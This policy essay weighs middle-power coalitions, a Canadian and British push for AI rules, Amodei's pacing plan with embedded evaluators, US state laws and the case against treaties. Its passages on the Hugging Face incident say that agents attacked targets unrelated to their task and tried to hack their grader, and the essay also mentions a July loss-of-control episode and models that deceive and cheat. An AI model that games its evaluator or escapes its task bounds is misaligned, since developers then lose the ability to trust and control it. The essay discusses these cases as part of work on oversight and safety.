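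The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The first forbids members to supply the most dangerous listed chemicals to states outside it, and the second lets members export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. Most large suppliers belonged to those treaties, whereas the largest supplier of advanced AI services would be outside this coalition. Companies in Germany or Singapore buy most of these services from American developers, so the import restrictions would immediately deprive members' own businesses of useful tools.

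If a non-member went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps:

1. stricter export controls,
2. sanctions on particular targets,
3. broad embargoes,
4. complete economic isolation.

The agreement would set a penalty in advance for crossing each red line, such as a training run above an agreed size, and all members would apply it together. Outsiders would then know what penalty to expect before they acted. No single member would have to decide when to confront a great power, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole group.

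Members could also go beyond economic isolation and use force. They would recognise extremely dangerous AI development as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence against it. This raises the same legal difficulty as the protective actions in Scher and colleagues' draft, but a much greater military one, because the most likely targets are two nuclear powers. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 belong to NATO and rely on American protection. A threat from them to bomb a data centre in Texas would not be believable, and the drafters hope that nobody will ever need the self-defence clause.

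The drafters have more confidence in the coalition's growth. Each new member enlarges the market that non-members lose and shrinks the group they can still trade with freely. Eventually, they argue, one great power could badly damage the other by joining. If China joined, for instance, the United States would face an embargo that included its main rival, and might then prefer to join as well.

This depends on timing. One critic of the plan objected that a leadership expecting superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. One of the drafters called the point reasonable, but thought harsh economic measures could still slow the programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence seriously. The plan therefore works best while the danger still looks distant, when governments are least inclined to make the sacrifices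 it requires.

### Which states the 20 per cent tests would require

The countries on the September list of the Call give a rough idea of how far away the starting point is. International Monetary Fund estimates put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and the 20 signatory countries produced about $18 trillion of it. By United Nations estimates they have about 500 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The following shares are approximate:

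| Members | World GDP | World population |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries on the September list | 15% | 6% |
| Those countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% |
| The 20 countries and India | 19% | 24% |
| The 20 countries, India and Japan | 23% | 25% |

The signatories fail both tests. Their combined GDP is about $5.3 trillion too low, a gap that only the United States or China could close alone. Britain and France together would close it, as would the 19 EU members that are not on the list. The president of the European Commission signed the Call, but she cannot commit those governments to sanctions, which require their unanimous consent.

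Population is the harder test, but India alone would make up the shortfall of about 1.15 billion people. Without India, the five most populous remaining countries (Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh) would all have to join, and the coalition would only just pass. If India joined, adding any one of Japan, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil or South Korea would also bring the coalition's share of GDP above 20 per cent. If members measured GDP by purchasing power, which gives more weight to poorer countries, adding India alone would be just about enough to pass both tests.

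This gives India a strong bargaining position. Russia had a similar one under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only once developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's emissions had ratified it. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the others needed Russia to reach that threshold, and Russia obtained European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization before ratifying. The protocol did take effect without the United States, but almost four years after the rejection.

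More governments have endorsed the Call since September. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) mentions more than 30 political leaders by the end of October, so the signatories' shares have probably risen. Ten more countries of average size would still leave the population share near 11 per cent. Endorsing the Call also commits a government to much less than membership would, because the signatories agreed to explore an institution and said nothing about embargoes.

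### Access to a combined market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something milder in a Project Syndicate commentary summarised by PYMNTS. They consider the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate and want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Developers would have to submit a model for testing and accept an independent audit before selling it there. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, has a similar complaint about voluntary promises, saying that the Paris Call of November 2026 lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

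This puts pressure on companies without involving their governments. OpenAI could comply without a decision from the White House, much as foreign carmakers meet European crash standards. LaForge and Orr would add pooled funding for safety institutes, shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents. They want middle powers to bring a joint agenda and red lines to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and expect this to encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

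LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible participants. Including the whole EU, the group produces about 29 per cent of world GDP, slightly more than the United States, and has about 29 per cent of the world's people. It would meet both 20 per cent thresholds in the more radical plan. Its members would also risk less by applying a product test to everyone than by imposing an embargo, because Washington would have weaker grounds to retaliate.

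A market-access rule formally covers only what a company sells in that market, but it can reach further because a developer cannot easily build an entirely separate model for one market. Leicht concedes this in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, even as he argues against the strategy. Earlier research reviewed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of the rules these countries have adopted, suggests that safety requirements for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model itself, and that European requirements could shape practice only if regulators specified them early enough. A test that begins when a finished model reaches the border is too late to influence how the developer trained it.

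Market rules also do not cover models that a company has not put on sale, like those in the July incident at OpenAI. The coalition could make sales of released models conditional on an audit of how the developer isolates its unreleased ones, but it would have to write that into the audit requirements. A Chinese laboratory working for its own government could ignore the scheme. The strength of the coalition's threat to deny market access depends on how much its combined market is worth to developers, compared with what Washington could withhold in return.

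### Building frontier models together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", should become frontier developers themselves. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the Abecassis who worked on the MIRI draft.) The paper puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the EU.

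Bridge powers can buy access to foreign models, adopt models whose weights are public, or support a national developer. According to the Blueprint, a country that buys access can be cut off, public models trail the best by months, and a national developer is expensive and likely to stay behind. Pooling resources is attractive because training a model costs the same for one country as for twenty, although the cost of running it rises with the number of users.

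Abecassis and colleagues extend past growth rates, 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for computing clusters, to estimate what the leading developers will pay:

| Cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These estimates are rough, and Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost between $5 billion and $10 billion by 2026. The estimates also leave out salaries, and a developer does many experiments and several large training runs each year. Still, the 20 signatories of the Call could pay for the 2028 cluster with about 0.1 per cent of their annual output. Leicht, who regards an allied project as a last resort, estimates that it would cost closer to $500 billion, or almost 3 per cent of that output. Governments have spent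 that much on wars and pandemics, but not on a shared laboratory.

The Blueprint also lists the five "gigafactories" that the EU plans by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it includes people who left Canada or India years ago and would have to be persuaded to return. The project would have a few core sites, with members contributing money, computing power, data or staff. Managers would need freedom to act quickly, because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier multinational projects.

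A shared model would strengthen the coalition by giving members a fallback, so they would have less to fear from an American threat to cut off access. Abecassis and colleagues also expect bridge powers with their own frontier capability to carry more weight in negotiations and to prevent the United States or China from setting rules alone. The partnership would not need to lead the field to do this. By offering researchers responsible work at the frontier, it might also push private laboratories to improve their practices to keep staff. And a group of states with differing interests would find it harder than a single government to withhold the technology from others.

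The Blueprint's weakness is that it assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them from American companies. It concedes that ending this dependence would take separate investment in semiconductors. The states that most need protection from Washington would therefore be building it with chips that Washington can refuse to export.

European governments have taken first steps. On 3 December 2026 President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced an initiative in which Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, will develop European computing capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that another 80 companies brought about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. That is a little over half the Blueprint's cost estimate for a single leading cluster in 2026. An analysis by Brookings, the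 Washington research institute, recommends that middle powers focus instead on AI for infrastructure, transport, health care and other regulated fields, where security and control matter more than cost.

The project also conflicts with the agreement against superintelligence. A competitive frontier model would need far more than the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, so a coalition that adopted their limits could not build one. Governments would have to choose between the project and the agreement, or build the model first and then offer to stop in exchange for restraint by others. Building first would add another competitor to the race that the coalition wants to end.

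### Pressure on one member at a time

All of these plans depend on governments standing together when Washington objects. If the United States threatened Canada with tariffs unless it left the coalition, Canada alone would bear the cost of staying, while every member would share the benefit. A large state can make the same threat to each member in turn, starting with the most exposed. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* describes bilateral pressure as Trump's preferred method and notes that it gives Washington more leverage than talks with a united bloc. The essay adds that a coalition in which everyone holds a veto moves as slowly as its least ambitious member.

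The middle-power agreement's drafters first answer the threat of American retaliation by having members act in unison, so that Washington has no single culprit to punish. That helps when members impose penalties, but it doesn't stop the United States from singling out a member afterwards. When a critic raised this, one of the drafters accepted that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He thought lasting protection would come from conviction, because a government that had joined for superficial reasons would be easy to break, while one whose leaders believed that even an American victory would end their country's independence would be hard to tempt.

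Punishing defectors would be awkward because members would have to penalize a partner already under American pressure, and the penalty would have to exceed whatever Washington threatened. It would be gentler to support the targeted state, either by compensating it from a shared fund or by retaliating together on its behalf, as the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows its members to do. Conviction is harder to build, and although the 2026 incidents have strengthened it in some governments, none of them has yet proposed an embargo.

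Some analysts think the middle powers should accept the bargain Washington would offer. An essay by Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but argues that the United States cannot be sure of beating China alone. It urges liberal democracies to help the United States in return for a share of the gains. A Chatham House analysis likewise concludes that deliberately aligning with one of the two great powers is the most coherent path for many middle powers. This is close to the Vassal's Wager, with terms negotiated in advance. A government that takes the deal can hardly join an embargo on its patron. Leicht goes further and calls the pursuit of leverage over AI development unrealistic. He thinks safety advocates in middle powers should focus on how their own countries use AI.

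### What Canada and Britain have done

Canada has been the more willing of the two to sign. In a speech at Davos early in 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together, and his government endorsed both the September Call and the Paris Call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that between the two Calls, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern secure AI.

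Advisers in Ottawa have been less confident. At a closed meeting at the British High Commission in June, one policy adviser said the Davos speech had led to little. If Carney called for a pause in AI development, an adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back it up. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also quotes an advocate who had met worried employees of the leading American companies. The employees doubted that their government was a reliable partner and wanted middle powers to step in. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the G7 summit for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one. Canada's policy therefore leaves room for a coalition that excludes the United States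 or one that it leads.

Britain has declined to sign either Call. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would act as an honest broker. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he announced an AI partnership with the United States in the same speech. His model for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency is the group's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into its own law. His AI minister has said the government will consider making companies report serious AI incidents.

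Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out its four principles:

- People must be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene.
- Developers must disclose risks and report incidents.
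- Independent experts must be able to assess how companies manage those risks.
- The public must benefit, for example through science and medicine.

Britain's AI Security Institute warned Burnham that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this remained highly uncertain. The institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

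The G20 works by consensus, so either of the two great powers could block the compact. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions wants something closer to a "coalition of the willing", which could go ahead without them. Another said that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays both remarks from Politico, which quoted the two anonymously. Politico compared the idea with the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, which has worked on a post-war security plan for almost two years and has not yet produced one. Few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham will probably begin with private talks and avoid any major announcement in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump.

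## The case for the leading country and its companies acting first

Burnham's compact needs the consent of every G20 government, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing needs both to sign. A company can slow its own work without asking anyone, and a legislature can bind the companies on its territory whatever other countries do. People who favour acting first argue that American developers are far enough ahead to take precautions now, and that their example and their government's bargaining power could then lead others to do the same.

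### Why the leader might be able to afford it

Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused completely. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk considered a milder slowdown and concluded that China's pace depends partly on America's, so Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and train on similar data at lower cost. ChinaTalk estimates that their lag of six or seven months would roughly double without this help.

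If American companies kept developing models but held each one back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese laboratories would get to learn from each model about six months later, so the American lead might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in research, would shrink that lead, though probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would fall back proportionally less.

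The option that best protects the lead does the least about loss of control, which can happen before release, as it did in July. Limits on training and on automated research address that danger more directly, but they use up some of the lead.

Amodei describes how one company's restraint could spread through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that the method works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

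### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that drew support from Altman and Musk, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

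He had thought earlier calls for a pause pointless, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

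1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
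3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards until laws are in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Evaluators make those standards more credible, because rivals would otherwise have to take a company's word that it had slowed down as promised.

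### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei added an outline for American legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model whenever it began to train it or use it internally, and not only before release. It would also report serious incidents.
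- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
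- **Pacing.** The government would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would set the levels. Amodei proposes no figures.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to the compute caps that Scher et al. and Finke recommend. As training methods improve, a compute cap allows more capable models, whereas a capability threshold stays tied to the danger. But, as with Wagman's warning signs, only someone with access to the model can tell when it has crossed the threshold. Capability thresholds therefore suit domestic law better than the global agreement he hopes will follow.

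Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have followed the rules.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic's first evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

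On 15 October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, has less access and needs permission to publish.

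In November, Anthropic went further and postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better, and barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on its successors for 14 days. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

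Others have followed in part. Altman said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and the companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. There is less sign of anyone copying the delay; Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

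METR published its first detailed findings on 5 November, from a review that Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded work. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It warned that the effect might be limited to well-specified tasks.

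The chief executive who asked the industry to slow down was therefore running a company that had nearly doubled its rate of progress. METR's data ran from mid-August to late October, so they don't cover the November measures, but they help to judge how large those measures were. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings about 0.9 years of extra progress. A six-week delay cancels about 0.2 years of that, or roughly a quarter, even if everything at Anthropic waits for the new model.

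The 14-day rule looks weaker still. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. With a two-week wait, each could have helped build the next. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of this research until about the time the third was finished, if the law counted the July model as a large enough advance. The legal limit Amodei proposes would therefore restrict Anthropic far more than the 14-day rule it has adopted.

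METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said that the public report understated how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is good evidence for outside access, because readers could not have learned of the understatement from the public report.

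The same episode exposed a weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the material could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, but it applies most strongly to the facts outsiders most need to judge how fast AI is advancing.

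### Why Amodei pairs restraint with export controls

Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his plan, the American lead makes the slowdown possible, since companies can spend extra months on safety only while no one is about to overtake them. Export controls protect that lead. He supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, limits on its remote use of foreign data centres, and stronger protection against distillation and the theft of models. In his essay of 30 November, he backs three bills on chip exports now before Congress.

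This lets the first two steps go ahead without Chinese consent. Even if Beijing never agrees to anything, American companies will have gained some time, and China will have more reason to negotiate if it is short of chips. However, export controls do not protect Anthropic from its American competitors. Amodei writes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six weeks make Anthropic lose more ground to Google and OpenAI than to DeepSeek. He therefore wants domestic law to bind all the American laboratories.

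### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

Amodei took the word "pacing" from a statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July. Its central request, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement's site listed 1,134 signatories that day, 867 of them by name, according to akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026). By 2 August the site listed 1,324, according to the blog of Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

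The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet and left open what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to answer that question. IFP found good evidence that companies were automating AI research, weaker evidence that this was speeding up progress overall, and mostly qualitative arguments about the dangers. As of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no acceleration in its independent tests. METR's later findings at Anthropic strengthen the evidence of a speedup, though only for one company.

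IFP would have the government define which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. Incentives would push a company that crossed a threshold to move staff and computing power into spreading the benefits of existing models, for example by developing applications, or into making further automation safer. IFP notes that under this scheme AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Amodei, by contrast, wants companies to slow the rate at which capabilities improve.

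In the meantime IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, chosen to be worth having even if the dangers prove small. Among them are:

- at least $84 million a year for CAISI;
- a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with hardware for testing it and prizes for the best methods;
- a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify what its chips are doing;
- tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, protection against theft and distillation, and more electricity for American data centres;
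- joint work with China on guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that a longer American lead would give more time to manage the risks and add leverage in negotiations. The verification measures matter most to the later stages of Amodei's plan. If engineers could show a rival government what a data centre is computing without exposing trade secrets, the two sides would need to trust each other much less. Nobody has yet built such a facility, and IFP proposes to find out whether it can work.

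### State laws

Three American states have already bound the leading developers without waiting for Congress or for China.

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not punish whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
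- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers. It too applies above $500 million in revenue and requires published frameworks, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

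OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which gives the state leverage over them that no middle power has. Meta could keep a model out of Europe, but moving its engineers out of California would be far harder. However, California's maximum fine for one violation is small, roughly a thousandth of the approximately $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues estimate for a leading training run in 2026.

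The Californian law also mainly requires disclosure, and officials cannot use it to stop a training run. It counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The intrusion at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar case would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Companies can also comply only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. He expects that a company could easily game a mandatory risk report if it wanted to. The Illinois audits may make that harder, depending on how much the auditors can examine beyond the documents.

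### Objections to the plan

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should let the AI industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares on the stock market. The head of a leading company has an interest in rules that preserve the current order. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly complained after the November essay that large companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, and that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulators honest.

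Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone, and he asks for binding laws like those for aviation and medicines. His proposals are not purely self-serving. A waiting period before a new model can assist research would most burden the company that relies most on its own models, and METR reports that Anthropic relies on its models heavily. But until a law passes, the companies choose their own examiners. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government money should eventually replace this arrangement. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

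On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set minimum conditions for the independence of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the conditions would bar evaluators from having other significant business with frontier companies or accepting pay that depends on their findings. A consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, such as Accenture, might struggle to meet the first condition.

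Others think the plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts the race to the top itself, because a company that stays at the front to set an example also pulls its competitors towards superintelligence. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would decide this.

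A more immediate difficulty is that President Trump refused the proposed slowdown, as the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Coordination between American companies needs government support, and a power to block dangerous models needs an Act of Congress, which he could veto. State laws and voluntary steps can go ahead without him. They cover disclosure and access for evaluators fairly well, but leave each company free to train its next model as fast as it likes.

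Beijing also objected. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping and quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips, and IFP lists a longer American lead among its aims. In June, the Toda Peace Institute had criticised Amodei's earlier proposals on similar grounds, arguing that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale and that the United Nations should help certify the most dangerous systems.

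The Cold War offers a partial reply. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the 1970s, yet the two superpowers signed limits on their missiles. China also agreed to the September dialogue on AI while American chip controls remained in force. The missile agreements, however, left each side able to destroy the other, and Moscow did not have to accept a permanent disadvantage to sign them. Amodei's plan would ask Beijing to accept safety rules while the United States tried to keep it behind, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as looser chip controls once inspectors could verify how China used the chips.

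## The case for doing without an international agreement

Trading looser chip controls for inspections would require an American president who wants such a deal, and Trump's government believes it can do better without one. People who would do without a treaty fall into two camps that otherwise have little in common. One relies on national rules, company commitments and stronger defences against harm. The other expects rivals to deter each other, because each could disable the other's most dangerous project before it is finished.

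### The administration's case

David Sacks was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and still advises the president. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said companies had exaggerated them beyond the evidence.

His main objection to regulation is delay. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a supervisory body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government oversight. He predicted that models would queue for testing like drivers at the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, and that this would "slow us down horribly", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He argued that the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take years, and that China would win while American companies waited.

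Sacks also responded to Amodei's September essay by arguing that companies that want to slow down do not need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay proved him right about a single company, but it did not solve the problem of coordination between competitors, for which Amodei wanted government help.

Sacks says existing security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Liability can still make companies careful, but it does little about a harm larger than any company could pay for.

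Trump said of AI at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He had earlier said the Justice Department could watch the technology if necessary, so he doesn't rule out oversight as long as it is American.

Trump's advisers disagree about how much oversight to have. In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have subjected models to an extended government review. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, then secured a weaker version. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk later stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Some officials looked into whether Sacks could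 profit from blocking regulation, because his investment firm owns stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Critics of Amodei raise similar doubts about his motives, but both men's arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### Why treaties might fail

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes the fullest case against an agreement. Keegan McBride teaches at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They support dialogue between governments but oppose binding limits on American AI, for four reasons.

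- People do not agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country, so governments with different political systems are unlikely to agree on it.
- Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and states guard closely. Developers had already refused early access to the first AI safety institutes.
- Authoritarian governments would not consider themselves bound, and would use the negotiations to weaken international norms.
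- If the United States accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

The disagreement over values is a problem for a treaty about how models should behave. It matters much less for a cap on computing power like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because two governments can count FLOP without agreeing on free speech. The point about access is stronger. Anthropic has opened its offices to METR, but METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose, and admitting Chinese inspectors would be a much bigger step.

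McBride and Thierer contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose components are scarce, expensive and hard to move. They concede that the most advanced AI also needs vast resources, but expect this to change quickly. So far, matching an older model has become cheaper every year, but Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the cost of the leading training run has been more than doubling annually. A treaty on the newest models would therefore cover few sites, though it would become harder to enforce for each generation of models as the technology spread.

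Their distrust of authoritarian states has some support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor, and notes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of these strategists think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

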